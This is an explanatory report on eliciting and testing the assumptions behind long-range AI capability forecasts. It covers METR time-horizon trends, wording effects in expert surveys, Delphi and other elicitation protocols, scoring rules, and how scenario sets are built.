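# Eliciting and testing the assumptions behind long-range forecasts of AI capabilities

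## What a long-range AI forecast assumes

AI forecasting estimates what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. It is about as old as the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, whose attendees answered a poll about future progress. Much of the effort since then has gone into predicting when machines will match people at most kinds of work. Forecasters call that point artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and they define both terms in several ways.

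A forecast about next month's AI systems can rely almost entirely on data, but a forecast about 2030 also has to rely on assumptions, because there are no data yet for the years in between. Here, an assumption is a claim that must be true for the forecast to hold, whether or not the forecaster states it. Some assumptions matter little. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the forecast or mean that a plan based on the forecast no longer made sense.

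### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, as in "a 70% chance by the end of 2030" or "my median is 2032", where the median is the date the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to happen before or after. A scenario describes one way the future could go, including who builds what, who reacts, and in which order. It may or may not carry a probability, and a detailed scenario is nearly always unlikely to happen exactly as written. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

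Real documents mix the two. *AI 2027*, which a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025, is a story about AI development through 2027, but it also contains many numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) could later check those numbers one by one in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, point out that two people can accept the same forecast and still choose different plans, because they differ in what they value, what they can do and how much risk they will bear. Defence planners routinely prepare for events whose probability they can't agree on. A plan can also depend on an assumption far more heavily than any forecast does, for example when it works only if an uncertain date turns out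 to be right. The commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, objects to plans that work only if the crucial developments come after 2027, and equally to plans that work only if they come in 2027.

### One sentence and what it takes for granted

Consider the sentence "AI will do a software engineer's job by 2030." It sounds like a single claim about a single date. Anyone who asserts it has also taken a position, knowingly or not, on five other matters:

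- Definition: what counts as doing the job.
- Trend: which measured quantity keeps growing, and how fast.
- Measurement: whether results on tests carry over to real work.
- Mechanism: what drives progress, and in particular whether AI speeds up research on AI.
- Background conditions: whether governments or companies slow development, and whether the money keeps coming.

A long-range AI forecast depends on how its target is defined. "Doing the job" of an engineer could mean that one system inside one company can do what an engineer does, that employers have put such systems to work, or that the effect has become visible in wages and hiring. Sarma and colleagues distinguish these targets as capability, deployment and societal transformation, and the gaps between them can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector trailed first adoption by two to four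 decades. Software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the delay with electricity is a poor guide to the delay with AI. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

Even forecasts that are all about capability can set very different bars. The AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. That is a much higher bar than "AI writes most of the code", which can be true while the company still needs its engineers. In surveys, small changes in a question's wording can move the median answer by decades.

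### The trend: time horizon and doubling time

The trend that forecasters of software work reach for most often is the time horizon. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take a person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them, ran each AI system on every task about eight times, and then fitted a curve to each system's results:

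p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, and p is the system's chance of completing it. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks the system can complete, but people often mistake it for the time a system can work unattended. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

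OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Across systems released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months. If the doubling time stays at D, the horizon after a time T is today's horizon multiplied by 2^(T/D).

Kwa and colleagues extended the line to tasks of one working month, which they count as 167 hours, partly because a new employee starts to be worth their pay after about that long. Going from 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, which at 207 days each would take until the end of 2028. Their central estimate is later, mid-2029, because o3 sat above the long-run line. The faster pace of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to about 2027, but they had only seven frontier systems from those years and put little confidence in the faster line.

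The paper's 80% interval for the date is only about two years wide, but it covers only noise in the data and choices in the fitting. It leaves out the possibility that the trend changes and the possibility that the tests misrepresent real work, and the paper attributes most of the uncertainty to these two. Error bars on long-range forecasts typically show only the uncertainty that remains if the assumptions hold.

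Counting doublings also assumes that each doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without requiring difficulty to rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and count as the same number of doublings.

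### From the trend to the job

METR measures time horizons on self-contained tasks that a program can score, but most jobs involve working with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are far shorter than the charts suggest and that the gap is growing.

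The forecaster then has to decide what time horizon an AI would need to do the job. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one month, without claiming that an AI with that horizon could replace an engineer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, at first required an 80% horizon of three years for the automated coder, then cut it to one year because a newly released system had impressed him. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that there might be no finite horizon that corresponds to the milestone. The forecast date depends heavily on the required horizon, which no measurement of the trend can determine.

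The largest disagreements about speed come from assumptions about the mechanism. If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each generation could help to produce the next one sooner, and progress would then be faster than a line fitted to past data predicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds experts divided on whether this could dramatically accelerate progress in the coming decade. AI agents do well on tests of research engineering, but real research has ambiguous goals, and it takes a long time to learn whether an idea worked. Sarma and colleagues also object that, as the remaining problems get harder, more automation may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace.

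Evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, became available in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

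The estimate nonetheless moved forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected AI that a company would prefer to all its human researchers to arrive in 2027. Before the report, the most bullish of them had given even odds of that happening before 2029. One uncertain estimate was enough to move the date this far, so the forecast clearly depends heavily on this assumption.

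They gave their new date "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To their credit, they stated this background condition, which forecasters often leave out. Sarma and colleagues likewise say that their analysis largely takes continued investment and improvement for granted. They list several things that could end it, none of which would show up in a chart of past test results: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash or regulation.

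### Agreement that isn't, and disagreement that isn't

The economist and the computer scientist disagree about dates because they are talking about different events. The reverse case is easier to miss. Two forecasters might both start from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and both say that AI will do a software engineer's job around 2030.

The first forecaster thinks a one-month horizon is enough. She expects growth in computing power to slow and the doubling time to lengthen to nine months. Reaching that horizon takes six and a half doublings, so she forecasts March 2030. The second thinks the job requires a one-year horizon, about 2,000 hours, which takes ten doublings. He expects AI-assisted research to keep the doubling time at six months, so he also forecasts the spring of 2030.

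A survey would record these two forecasters as agreeing. If the doubling time over the whole period turns out to be six months, his date stands and hers moves earlier, to mid-2028. If it turns out to be nine months, her date stands and his slips to late 2032. Nobody could tell from the dates they gave which forecast would shift by years in each case.

Real forecasts also change through several assumptions at once. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from a new belief about the trend, as he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Another part came from cutting the required horizon from three years to one, which is a judgement about what the job requires. Someone can accept the first revision without accepting the second.

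### Probability, calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast of 70% is hard to call right or wrong, because it implies a 30% chance that the event won't happen. But one can check a collection of forecasts for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they gave a 70% chance should occur. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who knows that 30% of a certain class of events occur can be well calibrated by answering 30% every time, and those answers are of little use for judging which of the events are more likely.

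The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, which is a useful benchmark. The score squares the error so that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Raising the number to look bold, or moving it toward 50% to look prudent, makes the expected score worse.

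But the score measures only how accurate the number is, so the two forecasters who agreed on 2030 would get the same score if they gave the same probability, even if one of them had understood the world better.

### Why the long range is hard

Long-range AI forecasts have sometimes worked. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. Almost all of the forecast's assumptions were sound. The target was clear, players and programmers both accepted the rating scale, and the ratings measured strength at chess, the ability being forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues treat this case as an exception. No comparable scale exists for machine intelligence in general, so most forecasters have had no way to measure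 progress towards their target.

Existing tests quickly stop being useful for measuring progress. MMLU, a set of exam questions across 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and later systems clustered just below the expert level, where the test could barely distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that each test covers a limited range of difficulty, so a trend on any one test soon reaches the ceiling. A forecast for 2030 may well depend on a measure that is no longer useful by 2027. The time horizon was meant to avoid this problem, but in May 2026 METR added a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

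AGI has not arrived, so forecasters can't learn calibration from past cases, as weather forecasters do from thousands of days on which it did or didn't rain. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and a good record on questions that close within a year may not transfer. Forecasts can also change what they predict by attracting money or regulation. Before the forecast date, people can examine only the assumptions behind a long-range forecast, and only if the forecaster can be persuaded to state them.

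## What expert surveys and panels reveal

A survey that asks for a date usually reveals little about the assumptions behind the answers. One remedy is to describe the same event in two ways and randomly assign each respondent one of the descriptions. The two groups' answers should roughly match if the wording makes no difference, so if they are far apart, people probably read something into one description that they did not read into the other.

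AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who have published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them responded in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the questions and results from that round.

### Every task, or every occupation

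Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to estimate when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others to estimate when "full automation of labour" would arrive, defined as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

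Surveys define HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), which reports on a 2019 survey, uses a less demanding definition than AI Impacts does. It requires machines that together outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The forecast dates from the two sources are therefore not directly comparable.

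Grace meant "task" broadly enough that a whole occupation counts as one complicated task, according to the LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*. On that reading, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than HLMI. Respondents have put it decades later in every round:

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap in years |
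|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The dates in the last row come from an article in Hungary's Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

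Each date in the table is calculated from all the responses and is not the answer of a typical respondent. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and take the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that fitting and averaging both involve judgement calls, so another analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

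Averaging can also make the 50% date unstable. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are sure that full automation will come around 2050, and the other 49 are sure it will come around 2150. The average curve passes 50% around 2050. If two of the 51 switch to the later date, it will not pass 50% until about 2150. Real opinion is less polarised, but the average curve for full automation climbs slowly. In the 2023 survey, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116. Modest changes of opinion can therefore move the 50% date by decades. This may partly explain why that date came forward 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the HLMI date came forward 13.

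### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the chance of HLMI reached 50% after 34 years in the fixed-years answers and after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities answers.

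Here the event, the definition and the instructions were identical, so a difference in what people believed about AI can't explain the result. Mentioning 50 years in the question may make that seem a normal distance to think about. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

Changing only the form of the question doubled the forecast time to HLMI. Asking about occupations instead of tasks roughly quadrupled the forecast time, from 24 years to 93. Wording alone could account for much of the second increase, but it is large enough that other explanations are worth checking.

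### What could explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for it. But other answers in the same survey, and the way people read the questions, offer some evidence about the possible explanations.

The evidence that inattention explains the gap is weak. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, and that an average of 96% answered each ordinary question they saw. AI Impacts had also tested the wording on trial respondents, who explained aloud how they understood each question. People can still finish a questionnaire without thinking hard, and some respondents did misread questions. In the paper's earlier preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note suspiciously many answers of exactly 0% or 100% to a question about the causes of AI progress. But careless answers would tend to scatter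 in both directions, and the gap has had the same sign in all four rounds.

Respondents may have thought the two questions covered different kinds of work. The preprint suggests that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, they should have expected manual trades to be automated last. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). This counts against the physical-work explanation, though it doesn't rule it out for every respondent.

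The list of occupations may itself have affected the answers. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then an occupation they chose themselves as hard to automate, before forecasting full automation. Those who answered the HLMI question had no such list and may not have thought about the hardest tasks. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but a 50% chance of reaching HLMI, which covers every task, within 24 years. This suggests that they overlooked such problems when forecasting HLMI, unless they thought the problems fell outside what human workers do.

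Some evidence points the other way. Respondents estimated what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 years to reach that level, which is close to the answer for HLMI and far from the answer for full automation. However, the calculation ignores acceleration and treats each area separately.

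Respondents were also told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question. Anyone who expected a war or a collapse in research might therefore have given a later date for full automation. This would explain most of the gap only if many respondents expected such a disruption and thought it would last a long time.

Finally, respondents may have included adoption even though the question told them not to. The mistake is easy to make. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues describe the full-automation estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question excludes deployment. If every respondent did the same and assumed a delay of two to four decades, as with electricity, that would explain 20 to 40 of the 69 years in the 2023 results.

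The gap between the dates seems most likely to have several causes, mainly the concrete examples and an unstated belief about adoption. AI Impacts could test this by varying one thing at a time. It could give some HLMI respondents the list of occupations first, add the clause about disruption to both questions, and ask everybody whether their date allowed for adoption. Until someone does this, anyone who quotes 2042 or 2047 as the view of AI researchers is relying on a choice of wording, since the same researchers gave dates in the 2090s or later when asked about jobs.

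Questions about risk show a similar effect. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, even though this narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. People seem to find an outcome easier to imagine when the question names a mechanism. The preprint also cites a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude when the question included example odds of other rare events.

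### How a Delphi panel works

Comparing two wordings can show that respondents hold an unstated assumption, but it takes some guesswork to say which one. The obvious next step is to ask people for their reasons and let them react to one another's. RAND developed the Delphi technique for this purpose in the middle of the last century. A typical forecasting Delphi goes like this:

1. A facilitator recruits experts and sends each of them the same questions. They answer separately, with an estimate and their reasons for it.
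2. The facilitator compiles the estimates and the reasons and removes the names.
3. Everyone reads the summary. Experts whose estimates lie far from the rest explain why.
4. Everyone answers again, and may revise. The facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much.

Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and lets the famous one change their mind without anybody noticing. The written reasons reveal the forecasters' assumptions. A facilitator who read them would notice that the two forecasters who agreed on 2030 had different time horizons in mind, and could ask both what horizon the job requires.

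Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the Delphi method to decide what people who study AI forecasting should work on, rather than to forecast dates. They invited 32 experts in economics, technological forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part. The experts answered four open questions, including what researchers should prioritise and which topics they were neglecting. Four facilitators merged duplicate ideas, grouped related ones, and sent the summary back for comment. In the second round, 12 of the 15 experts rated each question and method from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility. The average ratings were 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. One of their highest priorities was how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved.

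The weak point of a Delphi survey is the feedback. Once experts have seen the group's median, some will move towards it because the reasons persuaded them, and others because they don't like to stand out or don't want the effort of defending an outlying number. The final answers look the same either way. A panel that begins with one camp at 2030 and another at 2060 can end with everybody near 2040, a date that nobody had an argument for. The facilitator also decides which reasons to merge, and merging tends to remove the differences in detail that matter.

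The simplest protection is to publish the first-round answers and reasons along with the last. The "policy Delphi" goes further and aims to draw out opposing views. This fits Sarma and colleagues' view that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about the facts, about the model of how AI progress works, or about values, which a consensus date doesn't show.

### Structured elicitation

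More recent protocols try to keep the benefit of discussion while limiting the pressure to agree. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert first answers alone. For a quantity such as next year's longest time horizon, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and then says how confident they are that the truth lies in that range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from fixing on one number and adding a token margin. The experts then see one another's anonymised answers and discuss them with a facilitator, but they do not have to agree. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence that only some of them knew and, very often, to reveal that they had understood the question differently. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

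The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also starts with private judgements, usually a median and a range divided into quarters, but it ends with the experts agreeing on one probability distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets experts accept the group's answer without giving up their own views, and it makes them explain why an outsider should discount one argument and credit another. Unless the facilitator also keeps the private judgements and the reasons, readers will not know from the final distribution how far apart the experts were.

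Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on test questions, not by how much they agree with each other. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, but the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every answer. If an expert's ranges are the right width, about two of every 20 true values should fall outside them. If nine fall outside, the expert is badly overconfident and gets a weight close to zero. Among experts who pass this check, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

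Scoring experts on test questions exposes overconfidence that a confident manner might otherwise hide, though it doesn't show how they reason. For long-range AI forecasts, the main difficulty is choosing the questions. An organiser can test experts only on things like last month's benchmark results or next quarter's spending on chips, so weighting experts by their scores relies on the doubtful assumption that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

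### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers in each round, and in 2023 it expanded from two publication venues to six. It checked that researchers from the new venues answered much like those from the old ones. But when a forecast date changes between rounds, nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds or why.

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. The panel includes computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy specialists. The institute puts many of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists it selects for their strong record on short-range questions. It runs a new wave of questions roughly every month, and the eighth took place in April and May 2026.

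Surveying the same panel of experts repeatedly lets organisers distinguish a change of opinion from a change in who answered. They can also match revisions to events such as the release of a new AI system, and follow up on odd answers. But regular members get used to the questions and may want to look consistent, and the people who stay for years may differ from those who drop out.

The experts surveyed by LEAP disagree widely, as AI Impacts' respondents do, and the medians don't show this. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of LEAP's experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Researchers don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing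 of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot", though their dates ranged very widely.

Asking about both the near and the far future can reveal an unstated assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports two questions about METR's 80% time horizon. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The median expert's date for 8 hours was 2030, although that is only one and a quarter doublings beyond 3.4 hours and would come in autumn 2027 at the same pace. For both answers to hold, the doubling time would have to lengthen to well over two years.

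The superforecasters' median forecasts were 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028, which imply a much milder slowdown. The public's median forecasts were 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037.

The experts may expect progress to stall soon, or they may have answered carefully for 2026, with the current figure in front of them, and more vaguely for the distant date. The medians for the two questions may also come from different people. With a panel, the institute can show each expert their own two answers in the next wave and ask what they think will happen in between.

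### Rewarding honest answers decades early

Paying respondents for their time, as AI Impacts has done at $50 each, gets them to answer but gives them no particular reason to be candid or to think hard. An organiser can reward honesty by paying according to Brier score when a question closes next year, but payment for a forecast about 2060 would come too late to motivate anyone.

Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. The organiser forms two groups of skilled forecasters who can't communicate, and pays each member for accurately predicting the other group's median. Because both groups have the same task, neither has a shortcut the other could imitate, and a member's best guess at what careful strangers will conclude is usually what the evidence supports.

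Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her forecast and another group's median. She thinks there is a 60% chance of full automation by 2060, and the group's median turns out to be 55%. Her penalty for answering honestly is (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.0025, but it would have been 0.0625 if she had said 30% to look sober, so the rule favors honesty in this case. If she instead knows of evidence that the others have probably missed, and expects their median to be 40%, she expects a penalty of 0.04 for saying 60% and none for saying 40%, which gives her an incentive to leave that evidence out of her forecast.

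Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock tested reciprocal scoring in 2021 on questions whose answers they could later check. Forecasters rewarded by this method were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for being right. That is encouraging, but two skilled groups would probably both get close to the truth on short-range questions. It is much less clear that they would on a question about 2060.

The results are also easy to misreport. In one LEAP question, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say, in 2030, that a scenario of rapid progress came closest to describing the state of AI. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger repeated the claim. The two are different, because an expert who is certain that 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario sees no chance that a majority will. Comments on *Introducing LEAP, the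 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* record the correction that followed criticism.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, works with a single group. Each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

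Here the predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose researchers are asked whether AI will be able to do every occupation by 2060. On average they predict that 20% will say yes and 80% no, but 30% actually say yes. Each yes answer then scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41, and each no answer scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13. To encourage careful predictions, a second part of the score rewards people whose predictions are close to the actual shares.

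This should favour honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who privately thinks yes will tend to expect more yeses than someone who thinks no. They should therefore also expect yes to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, so they should expect answering yes to score best. The proof assumes a large group in which everyone else is honest and everyone started from the same background beliefs.

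In 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec tried the truth-serum method in a survey of more than 2,000 academic psychologists about questionable research practices. Of those given ordinary instructions, 0.6% admitted to having falsified data, compared with 1.7% of those for whom a donation to charity depended on their truth-serum score. The method can therefore draw out answers that people would prefer to keep quiet, which may be useful with employees of AI companies who privately doubt their employer's timeline. But unlike the psychologists, who knew whether they had falsified data, AI researchers don't know when HLMI will arrive, so their honest answers can still be badly wrong.

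Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum both reward a mistake if everyone shares it. Two groups that read the same papers and trust the same charts can predict each other perfectly while both are wrong by 20 years. The truth serum gives its highest scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted, whether or not they are correct. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' aggregate date for HLMI moved from 2060 in summer 2022 to 2047 in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A researcher who anticipated this change and answered 2047 in 2022 would have scored worse under reciprocal scoring than a colleague who guessed what everyone else would say.

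## Building scenario sets from stated assumptions

People who build a scenario set state their assumptions, vary them deliberately from one scenario to the next, and work out what the future would look like under each combination. When two scenarios differ, a reader should be able to trace the difference to an assumption. A survey, by contrast, collects dates, and readers have to guess what the respondents assumed.

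### How builders put a set together

Most builders follow roughly these steps:

1. List everything that might shape the outcome. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, started with 25 factors, including a public backlash, a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan.
2. Keep the factors that matter most and are least settled. Something important but predictable belongs in the background of every scenario.
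3. Give each remaining factor a few possible values.
4. Combine the values in every possible way.
5. Strike out the combinations that don't hang together.
6. Pick a handful of survivors that differ usefully from one another, and write each one up as a story.

Readers usually see only the stories, but scenario builders make many of their assumptions earlier, when they drop factors and rule out combinations. Readers can't see those assumptions unless the builders publish their reasons.

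Business planners often narrow their uncertainties to two, draw them as crossed axes, and write a story for each quadrant. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses the pace of AI advancement with trends in workers' skills to give four scenarios for 2030. In Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and workers are widely ready to use it.

Four scenarios built from two axes are easy to remember, and keeping all four combinations means nobody has to justify leaving one out. But a story about 2030 needs more than two facts. Its writer also has to decide, for example, whether governments cooperate or whether AI systems stay under control, and will tend to choose whatever fits the tone of that scenario. These choices are assumptions too, but neither axis records them.

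Morphological analysis keeps more factors and starts from the full grid of combinations. The Centre for Future Generations chose it partly because Norwegian security planners had used it successfully. But the grid grows fast. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2^9 = 512 combinations, too many to judge one at a time, so analysts judge pairs of values instead. Nine factors form 36 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 144 judgements. If analysts decide that two values can't occur together, that single judgement removes every combination containing both, which is 128 of the 512, or a quarter of the grid.

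### A grid of twelve

Take three uncertainties about 2030. Growth in AI capability slows, continues or takes off. Adoption is low or high. International cooperation is low or high. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A team that wanted fewer might strike out five of them:

| Combination | Number removed | Belief behind the removal | How it could happen anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability takes off, adoption is low | 2 | People quickly use whatever works | The developer keeps its best system for its own research, or the law restricts its use |
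| Capability takes off, adoption and cooperation are high | 1 | Only a race between countries pushes progress that fast | Several countries build the system together |
| Capability slows, adoption is high | 2 | Adoption follows capability | Firms spend years putting existing systems to work, as factories did with electric motors |

The team removed the five combinations because of its beliefs about cause and effect, not because any of them contradicts itself. A team with different beliefs would keep a different seven. For example, someone who thinks cooperation can survive only while AI is unimpressive might keep slow growth with high adoption and drop continued growth with high cooperation.

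The choice of which combinations to remove affects what users of the set can test. If a labour ministry tests a retraining scheme against the seven remaining scenarios, it will not consider a world where AI progress slows but firms adopt AI widely. Many people could need retraining in that world, even with little exciting news about AI. The list of removed combinations, with the reasons, may therefore be more useful than the stories, because readers can dispute each removal separately.

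### The Centre for Future Generations: reasons in the open

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* consists of five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The Centre finished the text in April 2025 and published an unusually full account of how it developed the scenarios.

The Centre cut its 25 factors to nine by asking which were causes in their own right. It dropped rapid uptake and job losses because it considered them consequences of other factors, such as how capable and autonomous AI systems are. This again assumes that adoption follows capability, but this time the Centre applied the assumption before drawing up a grid. The remaining nine factors include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, whether one developer leads its competitors by a year or more, and whether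 at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement.

The Centre then removed combinations for several kinds of reasons. It ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China in any world where AI has not greatly accelerated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not treat AI as a security priority without such gains. This is a causal belief, and it is doubtful because governments can start racing merely because they expect a breakthrough.

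Another removal depends on the unstated assumption that no Chinese developer will take a long lead. The Centre reasoned that, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of all its competitors while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. That is true if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead of all its competitors, both conditions hold, because the leading American developer is behind, and so less than a year ahead.

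The Centre also left out worlds where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought policymakers had more to learn from misuse. It says it does not consider the omitted worlds unlikely, but a reader who knows only the stories could mistake the omission for a prediction about open models. The Centre similarly dropped worlds with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align AI systems with their developers' goals, because it thought alignment mattered less where AI stayed weaker.

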